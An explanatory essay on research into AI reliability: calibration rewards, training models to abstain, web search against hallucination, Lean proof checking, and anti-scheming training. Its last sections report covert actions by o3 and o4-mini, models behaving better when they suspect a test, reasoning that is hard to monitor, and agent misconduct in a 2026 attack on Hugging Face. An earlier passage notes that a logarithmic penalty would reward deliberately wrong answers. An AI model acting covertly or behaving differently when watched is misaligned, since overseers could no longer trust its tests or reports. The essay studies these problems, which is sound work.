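Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this for stated confidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model also states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2,$$

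where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

The derivative of the average reward with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so the average reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the true probability $p$ that the answer is right. That maximum is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

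Some other penalties for miscalibration would encourage deliberate mistakes. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that is 50% sure of its best answer and says so averages a score of $0.5 + \ln 0.5$, or about −0.19. It could raise its score to zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with each reward. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two passages, and they removed one or both of those passages from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the copies on HotpotQA and six other question sets. In the table, "separation" is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half.

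| | HotpotQA, ordinary reward | HotpotQA, RLCR | Other tests, ordinary reward | Other tests, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Separation | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. RLCR improved this considerably, with almost no loss of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues had found that newer agents made little progress at this on GAIA, and the RLCR result suggests that the lag there is at least partly due to what developers reward. The result also supports the explanation that models guess because scoring rewards it, though the model tested was far smaller than the leading ones. On unfamiliar questions, its stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average.

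### Teaching a model when to stop

Stating low confidence doesn't help much if the model then goes ahead anyway. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes rewarding a model for how it chooses between attempting a task and using a safe fallback. The reward is 1 for a success, 0 for an error, and an amount $c$ in between for the fallback, which might be saying "I don't know", undoing changes to a database, or handing the task to another model. Attempting the task has a higher expected reward than the fallback only if the chance of success is above $c$, so $c$ sets a confidence threshold, much as a penalty for wrong answers does.

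Standard training with this reward often failed. In one maze, a small program could head for a distant goal or an easily reached safe square. It learned to go to the safe square every time when the fallback reward was 0.3 or more, and stopped using that square when the reward was 0.1. In reinforcement learning, a program learns only from what it tries, so one that almost always gives up has hardly any successes to learn from.

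Arora and colleagues therefore trained models to maximise

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$ is the chance of success on a task and $p_E$ the chance of an error. The logarithm makes rare successes count for more. An improvement from 1% to 2% success is worth about 35 times as much as one from 50% to 51%, whereas under the plain reward the two are worth the same. A model that has almost stopped trying therefore still has a strong incentive to start again.

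They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, adding a sentence to each problem that told the model how cautious to be. On AIME, a difficult American school competition, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 79.1% of problems incorrectly when told to be very optimistic. When told to be quite careful, it answered 8.9% incorrectly, and its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

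These figures imply that the careful version solved at most 18% of the problems, declined at least 73%, and was right in at most two thirds of the answers it gave. That is much better than about one in five, but still disappointing for a setting of $c = 0.8$, where the plain reward would favour answering only when the chance of being right is above 80%.

The caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, which includes unanswerable questions about history, medicine and geography, the careful setting scored 0.677, compared with 0.590 for the standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. The score measures how well a model declines the questions it should decline and answers the rest.

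In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, rewarding caution even increased the win rate. A model trained only to win won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. When training included a fallback reward of 0.5 for staying alive without finishing, the model won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that playing safely kept the model in positions from which it could still win.

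They also found that when they trained the 4-billion-parameter model with RLCR, its accuracy on AIME peaked after about 400 steps and then fell, while the quality of its stated confidence kept improving. This doesn't contradict the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best answer a model could choose, not how the model changes during training. The $p^2$ in the formula may be part of the reason. Raising the chance of solving a hard problem from 10% to 20% adds 0.1 to the ordinary reward but only 0.03 to RLCR's, so the model gains little reward from getting better at problems this hard.

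Arora and colleagues compared their model with the RLCR model from step 800, well after the latter's accuracy on AIME had peaked, and they acknowledge that this decline may partly explain why it did worse. They did not test programming agents or long tasks, where the ability to stop at the right time would be especially valuable.

### Looking things up

A model that can search the web can look up an answer instead of guessing or giving up. On short factual questions, search has nearly solved the problem. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, even though about 3% of the test's reference answers may be wrong.

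Search may also help models with less knowledge catch up. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives results for three models from late 2025. Answering from memory, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. On tasks with search, all three scored between 73.2% and 83.8%. The two sets of tasks contained different questions, so these scores don't measure how much search improved each model.

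HalluHard is a better guide to the errors that remain. It has 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming, many of them on obscure points. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims, except in programming. An automated judge then finds and reads the sources, including PDFs. The table gives the percentage of claims that the judge marked as hallucinated or, for programming, of whole answers.

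| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Claude's average and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, but it did not help GPT-5.2 with legal cases or Claude with programming.

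Most of the remaining errors involve real sources that don't support the claim. On research questions, search reduced GPT-5.2's rate of wrong or invented references from 28.1% to 6.4%. But 51.6% of its claims still included something that wasn't in the source, down from 73.8%. Claude did better, at 29.5%. The researchers suggest this happens because titles are widely available online while the details are often only in the full text, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. Better tools might therefore remove some of these errors without changing the model.

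These percentages are not rates of false statements, because a claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. The questions were also deliberately hard. When deciding whether a source supported a claim, the judge agreed with human readers on 87.9% of about 120 claims, while the two readers agreed with each other on 92.5%. The models are about a year old, and newer ones probably do better, since GPT-5.2-thinking without search had already improved on GPT-5-thinking by 11 points.

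### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics has a much stronger check than looking up a source. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules of logic. The author has to write the proof in the program's language, which requires far more detail than an ordinary mathematical paper.

With such a checker, an unreliable model can be part of a reliable system. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in only 5% of independent attempts. After 100 attempts, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one is valid, and the checker will identify it. Each further nine of reliability takes about 45 more attempts. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to find the few valid proofs among about 95 faulty ones.

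OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. Someone would have to check the proofs in the remaining 400 or so another way. A sign error is easy to overlook in a long calculation, but a proof checker would reject any step that depended on it.

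A checker guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, as long as the checker works and the author hasn't added an unproved assumption. It doesn't check whether the statement means what the author intended. For example, someone who wants to know whether two cubes can add up to a third might ask for whole numbers with $x^3 + y^3 = z^3$ and forget to exclude zero. The checker will accept 0, 1 and 1, which satisfy the equation but don't answer the intended question. A statement can also be true only because nothing satisfies its conditions, such as "every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square".

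A person therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof. The checker also doesn't show that the result is new or important, or that the accompanying text describes it correctly. Few other fields have a comparable checker. Tests for a computer program cover only some inputs, and a legal argument has no agreed set of axioms.

### Training against covert behaviour

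No program can check whether a model means well, so work on improving a model's conduct relies on weaker evidence. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, describes one of the most direct attempts. In deliberative alignment, a model learns to reason about a written set of principles before it acts. Here the principles prohibited deceiving people and taking covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task.

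Across a range of tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. These roughly thirtyfold reductions are large for training aimed at one kind of misconduct. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model treats a situation as real.

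Even with later models, it is unclear whether improvements carry over to new settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones, so the improvement did not come simply from refusing more. But six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the card's alignment section to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and to clarify which tests it had built after training. The clarification matters because success on a test that resembles the training is weaker evidence of how a model will behave somewhere new.

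OpenAI also monitors its agents' reasoning and actions rather than relying on alignment training alone, although it found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, ten months after the anti-scheming results, showed that low rates of scheming in OpenAI's tests had not prevented serious misconduct by its agents. The main model involved was an unreleased prototype, so the attack doesn't show that the anti-scheming method fails in finished products.

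### Why effort succeeds in some places

Work on reliability has produced the clearest results where checks were quick and exact. This suggests that neglect is not the whole explanation, because if it were, such work should succeed about equally well everywhere. An answer key was enough to improve models' confidence estimates and their decisions about when to abstain, and a proof checker can remove nearly all logical errors. Search made invented references much rarer, but claims that misrepresent a real source take longer to check and remained common. The measured improvement in covert behaviour was very large, but it is the hardest to trust.

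Of the proposed causes, the reward has the strongest support. When Damani and colleagues changed only the reward, a model that had learned to be overconfident became much better calibrated. Giving models access to missing facts also helped, which supports the view that missing facts cause many hallucinations. But missing facts can't be the only cause, because models often misreport the right source even when they can look it up.

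Neglect is still part of the explanation, because developers choose what to reward. Damani and colleagues published their reward formula in July 2025, and it adds only one term to the usual one. Yet leading models released since then have differed greatly in how often they guess. Some companies may have cared more about accuracy scores, or may have found that the method lowers accuracy too much in large models, as it did late in training in the experiment by Arora and colleagues. Comparing two versions of a leading model, trained with and without the extra term, would help decide between these explanations.
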